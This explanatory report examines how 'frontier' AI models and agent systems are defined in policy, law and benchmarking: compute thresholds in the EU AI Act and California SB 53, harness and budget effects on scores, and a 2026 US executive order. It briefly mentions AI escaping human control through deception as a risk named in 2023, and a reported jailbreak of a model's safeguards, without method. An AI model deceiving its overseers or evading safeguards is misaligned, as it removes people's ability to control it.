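# How "frontier" is defined for AI models and agent systems, and how the definition depends on date, tools and budget

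## What "frontier" means for a model and for an agent system

In artificial intelligence, "frontier" is the usual word for the most capable technology of the day. People apply it to both models and agent systems. A model is a large neural network that takes in text (and often images) and produces text in reply; GPT, Claude and Gemini are families of models. An agent system joins a model to software that can carry out actions, such as running commands or searching the web, and continues for many steps until the task is over. The criteria for calling a model or an agent system "frontier" matter because lawmakers attach duties to the label and companies use it to sell products.

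### The term since 2023

The policy use of "frontier" took shape in 2023. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" that could be dangerous enough "to pose severe risks to public safety". Developers train a foundation model on broad data, and others can then adapt it to many tasks, so a system that only designs toxic molecules falls outside the definition, however dangerous it is. The dangers the paper described included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and escaping human control through deception.

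"Frontier AI Regulation" defines frontier models as those that could have dangerous abilities, so that rules would apply before anybody knew whether a given model was dangerous. Nobody could reliably predict when such an ability would appear, so a regulator would have to recognise a frontier model before its developer had built it. The paper suggests looking at models that advance the state of the art, or at models whose training takes more than some very large amount of computation. Its example is 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a computer performs), which it estimates would cost around $100 million or more. It presents neither option as fully satisfactory and calls frontier AI "a dynamic category". Later definitions mostly use one of these two options.

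On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Their announcement (Anthropic, 2023) defined frontier models as large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" and can do a wide variety of tasks. Read literally, this definition excludes every existing model, since none can exceed the most advanced ones. It would fit only the next model, and only until its release. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to a meeting at Bletchley Park that autumn, avoids this problem by describing frontier models as ones that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced models. By the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, the definition had expanded to cover "models or systems", as the law firm Freshfields reported in *Seoul Summit sees further developments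 in international governance of frontier AI* (2024).

The Forum has since replaced its definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months". If model X comes out in January 2026 and beats everything before it, and a better model Y follows in March 2026, X keeps the label until March 2027, when Y has been out for a year. The Forum chose this generous rule so that more organisations could take part in its work.

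### A relative sense and a threshold sense

These definitions use "frontier" in two senses. In the relative sense, a frontier model is one of the best at a stated date, so it can lose the label without changing when somebody else releases a better one. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, lists seven frontier models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4. The list applies to its publication date, 15 May 2026, and could be out of date by June.

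In the threshold sense, a frontier model is one that has passed a fixed line, regardless of what other models exist. The EU and California base that line on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. AI companies set other lines in their own safety rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the main kinds. Compute is easy to measure, but a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless, so the Forum would use it only as a first filter. A risk threshold, which limits the estimated probability and size of a harm, comes closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators can use such limits because they have a long record of failures to calculate from, but AI has no such record. Most companies have therefore settled on capability thresholds, which are abilities that require extra safeguards if a model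 has them. One example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen.

A model can be frontier in one sense but not the other. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations stays above the threshold even after many better models exist. A model can also lead every test while staying below the threshold, because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computation. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this second problem and suggested a threshold that would fall over time by a formula.

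The newest definition, in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), is still relative but broader. It covers the leading models and also the agents, groups of agents and robots that developers build on them. It has no fixed compute threshold, and its boundary shifts with "tools, permissions and operating environments".

Companies also use the word more loosely. Amazon's *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build, secure, and operate software* (2025) defines frontier agents as a class of autonomous, scalable agents that work for hours or days without constant supervision. This definition describes how the agents work without comparing them with rivals or setting a threshold, so it is closer to a product category than to either sense above. Sexton, by contrast, uses the word only for models. In the memo, OpenAI Codex, Claude Cowork and OpenClaw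 are agentic systems, which may or may not run on a frontier model.

### What the agent system adds

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The base model, meaning the trained model without any software around it, is only part of an agent. It receives and writes text in units called tokens (words or pieces of words), and its developer charges by the token. It cannot open a file itself, so a program called the harness does that and controls much else. Some writers call the harness a scaffold, and the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, describes an AI agent as a model plus a scaffold.

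*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) follows one small job through the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project. Before calling the model, the harness builds the context from standing instructions, a list of available tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search), a note on which folders the agent may write to, and the name of the current folder. The user's one-sentence request comes last.

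The harness then calls the model with all this text. The model replies with some reasoning and a request to run a shell command that prints the current README. The model only writes the command, and the harness runs it on the user's machine. The harness then adds the file's contents to the earlier text and calls the model again with the longer text. One user request can take hundreds of such rounds.

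How Codex manages this text affects cost and quality. Each call repeats all the earlier text, so Codex keeps that text unchanged and adds new text at the end, which lets the server reuse its earlier computation. An early version of Codex sometimes listed certain tools in a different order between calls, which prevented this reuse. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. When a long job approaches that limit, Codex replaces the accumulated history with a shorter version. However capable the model is, it can't use details that the shorter version omits.

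Real runs often go less smoothly than Bolin's example. Suppose the command had pointed to the wrong folder. One harness passes the error message back so that the model can correct the path, another retries by itself, and a poor one crashes. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that on two tests, one of scientific programming and one of reproducing published research, almost every run included a failed tool call, even when the agent went on to solve the task. Across the three tests whose logs they analysed, agents that repaired an error mid-run were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed. This correlation may partly reflect easy tasks, on which agents are more likely both to repair errors and to succeed.

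The run stops when the model writes an ordinary message to the user, here that it has added the diagram, instead of another tool request. The harness then ends the run whether or not the diagram is any good. Other stopping rules are also common. Anthropic's guide to agents, which Willison quotes in *Building effective agents*, mentions a maximum number of rounds. Developers can also limit spending. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) noted in *AI Agents That Matter* that the developers of SWE-Agent, a coding agent, capped each run at $4, which would stop a model that needs $5 before it finished the job.

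### A score with four inputs

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write an agent as a pair, model and harness, and count retries, stopping rules and control of the budget among the harness's jobs. For comparing scores it helps to pull the budget out and to add the date. On any given test, the score is then a function of four things:

S(M, H, b, t)

M is the base model, H is the harness and its tools, b is the budget, and t is the date of the measurement. The budget is the limit on money, tokens, time or machine resources for a run. It also covers reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers or acts, because this affects how many tokens the model uses.

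A change in the harness, the budget or the date can change the score even if everything else stays fixed. The UK government pointed out in 2023 that better harnesses raise a model's performance without changing the model itself. To show the effect of budget, Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a code-writing system whose accuracy rose from close to zero on a first attempt to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. The date matters because a product can change while its name stays the same. In their 2025 work, Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, without telling anyone. They also noted that the price of OpenAI's o3 had dropped by 80% since its release. After a cut of that size, the same dollar budget buys five times as many tokens.

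It follows that the leader can change too. Suppose that model P scores 60% and model Q 50% in one harness, while in another P scores 55% and Q 65%. Which of them is at the frontier has no answer until somebody names the harness. Real harnesses do favour different models: on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Kapoor and colleagues got better results from Claude models with a harness called BrowserUse and from OpenAI's models with one called SeeAct. A model that wins at $10 a task may likewise lose at $1, and the date settles which rivals exist at all. In the relative sense, then, "the frontier" is shorthand for

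frontier(H, b, t) = the model M, of those available at t, with the highest S(M, H, b, t)

and it is undefined while H, b or t is missing. If one model won in every harness and at every budget on a given day, a speaker could safely leave out H and b. But that would be a finding, and somebody would have to run the tests to get it.

Testers choose the harness (H) in two ways. A locked-harness comparison runs every model in the same harness, so that differences in the results come from the models, although the harness may suit one model better than the others. Other comparisons run each model in the best harness available for it. These rank agent systems, and a system may come first because of its model, its harness or a good fit between them.

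A training-compute threshold avoids most of this, because training compute depends only on M. Anderljung and colleagues liked that it is simple, objective and knowable before training starts. But it gives a regulator only a rough idea of what an agent using the model can do. A capability threshold is more informative about this, so it also depends on H and b. A model may fall below the threshold when tested on its own and cross it with better tools. The UK government warned that frontier AI could be more capable than evaluations indicate, citing better tools and scaffolds among its reasons.

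### The cost-accuracy frontier

Instead of fixing one budget, a tester can plot score against cost and keep every system that is the best buy at some price. This gives the cost-accuracy frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on score without costing more. Take three invented systems:

| System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $10 |
| B | 75% | $1 |
| C | 70% | $2 |

C is off the frontier because B scores higher at half the cost. A and B are both on the frontier because A scores higher than B but costs ten times as much. B gives the best score for budgets from $1 to just under $10, and A gives the best score from $10 upwards.

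C has real counterparts. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues compared published coding agents with a simple method of their own on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Their method called GPT-4 again whenever its program failed the example tests, up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time. The best of the published agents was not significantly more accurate, and one of them, LATS, cost over 50 times as much, a difference that a ranking by score alone would not show.

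Both Kapoor papers refine this by making the frontier convex. Suppose a fourth system, D, scores 76% for $6. No single system beats it, since A costs more and B scores less. But a user could send each task to A with probability p and to B otherwise, at an average cost of 1 + 9p dollars and an average score of 75 + 5p per cent. With p = 5/9, the mixture costs $6 and scores about 77.8%, which beats D, so D is not on the convex frontier.

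A price change can move the frontier even when no score changes. If A's price fell by 80%, as o3's did, A would cost $2 and B would stay on the frontier as the cheaper option. If it fell by 90%, A would cost $1 and B would drop off. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues advise researchers comparing models scientifically to avoid dollar costs, while people choosing an agent should go by current prices, because those are what they will pay.

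## The EU and California: the frontier as an amount of training compute

The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) both impose safety duties on developers whose models took more than a fixed amount of computation to train. This is the threshold sense of "frontier", although the AI Act's own term is a general-purpose AI model "with systemic risk". The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations, in California. Exceeding the EU threshold creates a presumption that the developer can contest, whereas California's threshold is part of the definition, so the developer can't contest it.

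### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the current text of the EU rule. A model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

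*Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is relative, similar to the one the UK government used in 2023, and the Act uses a fixed amount of training compute as a proxy for it. The recital describes training compute as only one of the relevant approximations for capability, based on the state of the art when the Act entered into force in August 2024.

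The label can apply to a model that does not exist yet. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Because large training runs require providers to commit many chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the run starts. Providers must then test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

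A provider can argue in its notification that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones despite its training compute. The extra duties apply unless and until the European Commission agrees. Pointing to safeguards will generally not work. The Commission explains in a longer list of questions and answers that safeguards may make a risk acceptable, but the model still presents it.

The Commission treats all versions that one provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training, on broad data) as a single model. Developers often improve a model several times after that run and sell each version under a new name. A release with a new name and much better scores may therefore legally count as an old model, and may benefit from the 2027 deadline if the first version was on the market before August 2025.

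A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission treats a change as significant if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that compute, and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Designation, autonomy and tools

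The Commission can also designate models below the training compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Recital 111 gives examples of these criteria: the size or quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, and the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to". In its answer on AI agents, the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation, citing point (e) of the annex.

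The harness, which supplies an agent's tools, can therefore affect a model's legal status. It is less clear how the Commission would apply the criterion, because a model has no fixed set of tools. It may have none in one product, and a web browser and a shell in another. To judge "the tools it has access to", the Commission would have to decide which products to look at, or which harness to test the model in. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

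The Commission still designates models, and the Act has no separate category for AI agents. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, because it has an interface and other parts that a model lacks. Suppose a small company builds a harness around another firm's model, and the resulting agent outperforms everything else on the market. The company has used no training compute, so it falls below the one-third guide for becoming a model provider. The guide is only indicative, and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But the harness does not change the model, so the Act's rules for AI systems fit such a company more naturally.

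### California's definition

SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, uses the word "frontier" throughout. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI laws. Because integer operations count, a developer could not stay under the threshold by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic. SB 53 defines a foundation model much as Anderljung and colleagues did.

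The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the first run and later another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model, perhaps long after its first release.

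A start-up might take someone else's model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and fine-tune it with a tiny fraction of that amount. The original training run exceeded the threshold, but SB 53 puts its duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, the start-up is not a frontier developer because it did not use that much computing power itself. The EU's one-third guide leads to a similar result.

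SB 53 also has a revenue test, which affects a developer's duties but not which models count as frontier models. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and report to the state on risks from their own internal use of their models.

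SB 53 requires a developer's safety framework to explain how the company sets and assesses its capability thresholds. The law thus uses compute to select the developers and lets them choose the tests of what their models can do. The Frontier Model Forum recommended much the same division when it described compute as a first filter. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, but other software plays no part in deciding which models are frontier models. The law's definitions also contain no counterpart to the EU's power to designate models.

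### One model and two lines

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute from two numbers that a developer knows in advance:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are another name for the model's weights. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 2 × 10¹¹ parameters (200 billion) and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens (20 trillion), the estimate is

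6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This amount of training compute is 2.4 times the EU's threshold and less than a quarter of California's. The EU therefore presumes that the model has systemic risk, but under SB 53 it is not a frontier model.

The European Commission lets providers choose how to calculate the total and offers two approaches, one based on the model's architecture, like the sum above, and the other on hardware. A hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the run achieves and the running time. For 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 35 days, the result is again about 2.4 × 10²⁵. An outsider who knows only the size of the data centre and the length of the run could make the same estimate.

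Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text written by another model, and generating that text can add to the EU total. The Commission counts the computation used to generate the text, unless the text is publicly accessible, but not the computation used to train the model that wrote it. If a model with 10¹² parameters wrote 5 × 10¹² of the tokens in the example, generating them would take 10²⁵ FLOP at two operations per parameter for each token, bringing the EU total to 3.4 × 10²⁵. Synthetic data is not on SB 53's list of what to include. To cross California's threshold by further training, the developer would need another 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the computation of the first run.

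Neither total includes the computation used to run the finished model for users. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six, so the two amounts are equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it trained on, or 6 × 10¹³ tokens in the example. The legal total stays at 2.4 × 10²⁵ no matter how many more tokens users process. It also stays the same whether a user lets the model work for a few seconds or a day, although the longer run may get much better results.

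Training compute also doesn't reflect the harness or tools, because it depends only on the base model. The example model has the same training compute whether it answers questions in a chat window or controls a computer, and fixing a harness fault that made it fail half its tasks wouldn't change that figure. The EU takes some of this into account after classification, when the provider's risk assessment has to consider the model's autonomy and its use in agents. But only providers whose models meet the compute threshold or are designated by the Commission have to make that assessment.

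### How many models lie above each line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028 (90% intervals). The paper, published in April 2025, took its 10²⁶ threshold from a US export-control framework of January 2025. California's SB 53, which passed later, uses the same number.

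Kumar and Manning began with the total computation available for AI and worked down to individual models. One estimate in the literature was that this total would grow 3.4-fold a year, while training compute had historically grown 6.3-fold a year. They gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, giving about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. The rest would go to experiments, running models and other uses.

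Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using a database from the research group Epoch AI with 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023. Large models used most of the compute. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one, Google's Gemini Ultra at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, used 90% of the year's training compute. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest model would use between 5% and 50% of each year's total. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew models at random in each size range until the models had used up that range's share of the compute.

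Their results, as medians with 90% intervals in brackets, were:

| Year | Total above 10²⁵ by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

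The last column uses a relative threshold, which rises with the largest training run so far. Its median stays between 14 and 16. This can't be compared directly with 165, because the first two columns are running totals and the last includes only each year's new models. Subtracting each year's median above 10²⁵ from the next year's gives about 32 new models in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. By 2028, the fixed EU threshold would therefore cover about three times as many new models a year as the relative one.

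The relative count is also stable in large part because the simulation scales everything to the largest run. Suppose developers spend 10²⁷ FLOP in a year on training released models, and the largest model takes 20% of it, or 2 × 10²⁶. If models within a factor of ten of the largest use 90% of the total and average 7 × 10²⁵ each, there are about 13 of them. If the total and the size of every model then double, there are still about 13. The count was less steady in the historical data, going from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

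Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% intervals. This is limited support for their totals, because they had used data from the same years to build the model. For the end of 2024, they estimated 23 models above 10²⁵ and Epoch AI counted 24, which is better evidence, although they had taken the size of that year's largest model from the data. The database also leaves out models that are neither well known nor expensive. This lowers the medians, but probably not by much near the top, where almost every model is notable.

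Kumar and Manning's last counts are from April 2025, when about 30 public models were above 10²⁵ and two were above 10²⁶. A year later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's line in the coming months. This fits the forecast of 32 new models in 2026, but it is also a prediction. A count at the end of 2026 will test the forecast, which predicts between 51 and 119 models above the EU's line and between 12 and 38 above California's.

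None of these numbers is a count of regulated models. The EU does not regulate models that are available only outside the EU, for example only in China. Kumar and Manning were also unsure whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose, though the Commission has since included some of them in its guide to that term. They warned that the number of regulated models could be higher than forecast if the rules covered companies that modify models, for example by adding software around them. The Commission's one-third guide, published three months later, makes that less likely.

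### A fixed line or a moving one

Kumar and Manning sketch how a relative threshold might work. At the start of each three-month period, a regulator looks up the largest training run so far. Any model trained during that period faces extra requirements if it uses at least a tenth as much compute as that run. At the end of 2023 the largest run was 5 × 10²⁵, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10²⁴, and the example model, at 2.4 × 10²⁵, would have been well above it. After a run of 5 × 10²⁶, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁵, and a new model trained with as much compute as the example would fall below it.

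A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far keeps the regulator's workload roughly constant and stays closer to what people mean by "the frontier". It requires reliable knowledge of the largest run's size, which the developer may prefer to keep secret. It also makes a developer's duties depend on competitors, who can raise the threshold with larger runs but cannot lower it. A developer that plans for today's threshold may therefore turn out to be exempt, but will not face unexpected duties.

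Kumar and Manning themselves raise a more serious difficulty, which is that a model's danger may depend on the absolute amount of compute used to train it. If a model trained with 10²⁶ operations can help somebody make a biological weapon, it can still do so after another company trains one with 10²⁸. A relative threshold would stop covering new models trained with 10²⁶ operations just as more companies became able to afford them.

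### The case for and against compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for using compute. Like Anderljung and colleagues, they value it as an objective number that a developer can know early. They also argue that it correlates with models' capabilities and risks, and that outsiders can verify it. They conclude that compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention.

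*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a paper by Cohere, an AI developer with an interest in the rules, cites growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk, because other factors also affect what a model can do. Heim and Koessler can accept this, since a first filter needs only a correlation. But the EU can correct the filter's errors more easily than California can. Under EU rules, a provider can contest the status of a harmless model above the threshold, while SB 53 has no such procedure. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, whereas California would have to change its law. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

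The objection about ageing is harder to answer, because a fixed threshold can become outdated in two opposite ways. One is that chips get cheaper and budgets grow, so ordinary models eventually pass a threshold meant for exceptional ones. The largest training run in 2023 used five times as much compute as the EU's threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that two models will exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, by the end of 2026. By this reasoning, the threshold is too low and should rise.

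Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computation. Suppose that some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and that the requirement halves every year. After one year, a model with this ability can fall below California's threshold. After four years, the ability takes only 6.25 × 10²⁴ operations, so the model can fall below the EU's threshold too. This is a reason to lower the thresholds over time, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023.

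Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models of the day should rise with the largest training runs, while one meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall as algorithms improve. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities points to a rising threshold because it compares models with the most advanced ones. So does the stated purpose of SB 53, which is to track the "very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind them. However, a rising threshold misses more of the dangerous models that were trained with less compute. The EU can use its power of designation to cover these models, but California has no way to do so yet.

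Testing capability directly would avoid the problem of efficient small models. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's research centre publishes, proposes a way to do this for the AI Act. It applies a statistical method, principal components analysis, to scores from a varied set of benchmarks to find the few underlying quantities that explain most of the differences between models. A model that scores high enough on such a measure would have high-impact capabilities whatever its training compute. However, nobody can test a model before it exists, and the result depends on the harness and budget of the test. A US executive order of June 2026 also relies on capability tests.

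### Updating the numbers

Article 51 of the AI Act says the Commission must amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, which does not need a new law. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Commission's research centre, recommends regular reviews by regulators and experts. It also recommends that the duty to notify begin when a company commits the resources for pre-training, since it is unclear how certain a provider must be that a model will exceed the threshold.

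In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* described an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Both reports can be true, because the Commission may review the threshold and leave it unchanged.

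The first substantive amendment to the AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules for general-purpose models continued as planned, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's page gives the text of Article 51 as consolidated on 27 July, with a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations and no amendment marked. The page still showed this version in late November 2026.

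There is less public evidence about designation. The Commission's two question-and-answer pages describe the procedure, but as of April 2026 they named no model that had gone through it. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the panel whose alerts can start the procedure has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement was about to begin in August. The Commission may have designated a model since April. Either way, the systemic-risk rules already cover many models, because a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is covered without a decision from the Commission.

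By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". It must consider federal and international thresholds and the views of companies, academics and others. It must also favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. These three criteria resemble Heim and Koessler's reasons for choosing compute, so the Department may prefer a new compute threshold to a test of capability. The Department can only advise, and the legislature would have to vote on any change to the 10²⁶ threshold.

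## The US executive order of June 2026: the frontier as a classified test result

The US federal government defines the frontier by testing what a model can do. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, an AI model becomes a "covered frontier model" when its "advanced cyber capabilities" reach a threshold that officials choose. The order contains no compute figure or revenue test, and the testing process is classified.

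The order does not define advanced cyber capabilities, but the events behind it suggest that its drafters meant the ability to find and exploit security flaws in software. In April, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could do both. This alarmed Silicon Valley and Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

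### Who tests and who decides

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to develop the tests and determine the threshold. The NSA handles electronic spying and code-breaking, and CISA helps defend civilian networks. The order does not specify who runs the tests from day to day. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model has reached it, or both.

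The same three bodies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the model goes to those partners. If the partners are due to receive a model on 1 October, for example, the government could have it from 1 September, and the public might not get it until November. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft Trump rejected in May allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

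The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing. Because a model that can find security flaws can also help people fix them, the order tells officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

The order's definition covers different models from the compute-based laws in the EU and California. It applies to any "AI model", so a specialised model that only finds software flaws could qualify, although neither law would cover it. But a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would not qualify if it was poor at hacking.

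### Two interventions before the deadline

On 12 June, seven weeks before the tests were due, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the US, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company complied by disabling both models for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Access began to return on 1 July.

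Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision as arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way to make a model do things that its safeguards should prevent, apparently prompted the decision. A jailbreak gives more people access to what a model can already do without making it more capable, so a finished cyber benchmark would not have detected the problem unless it also tested the safeguards.

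On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. The company said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI could hardly refuse after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The think tank, a critic of the administration, has no direct evidence of OpenAI's motives. But the timing fits its argument, and a company that expects export controls if it refuses is not choosing freely. In both cases the government restricted a model before the deadline for defining a covered frontier model.

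### A framework that officials won't publish

*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) cites a White House official as saying the framework was complete by the deadline. Officials went through it with selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework reportedly does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

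If these accounts are right, the framework is narrower than the order. "State-of-the-art" makes the label depend on what other models can do, so a new model with dangerous hacking skills might escape it because better models already exist. The closed-source condition excludes open-weight models, which anybody can download. If an open and a closed model got the same score on the NSA's tests, only the closed one would qualify, even though users can more easily strip the safeguards from the open one. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they might add open-weight models later.

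On 1 September, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The government replied on 30 October that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which run to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of them. One is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and another is a May draft of the order. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

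The earliest of those messages dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release. Officials may therefore have been treating a model as covered five weeks before the deadline for the threshold. But the government wrote the index in October and may have applied the new term to something that had no name in June.

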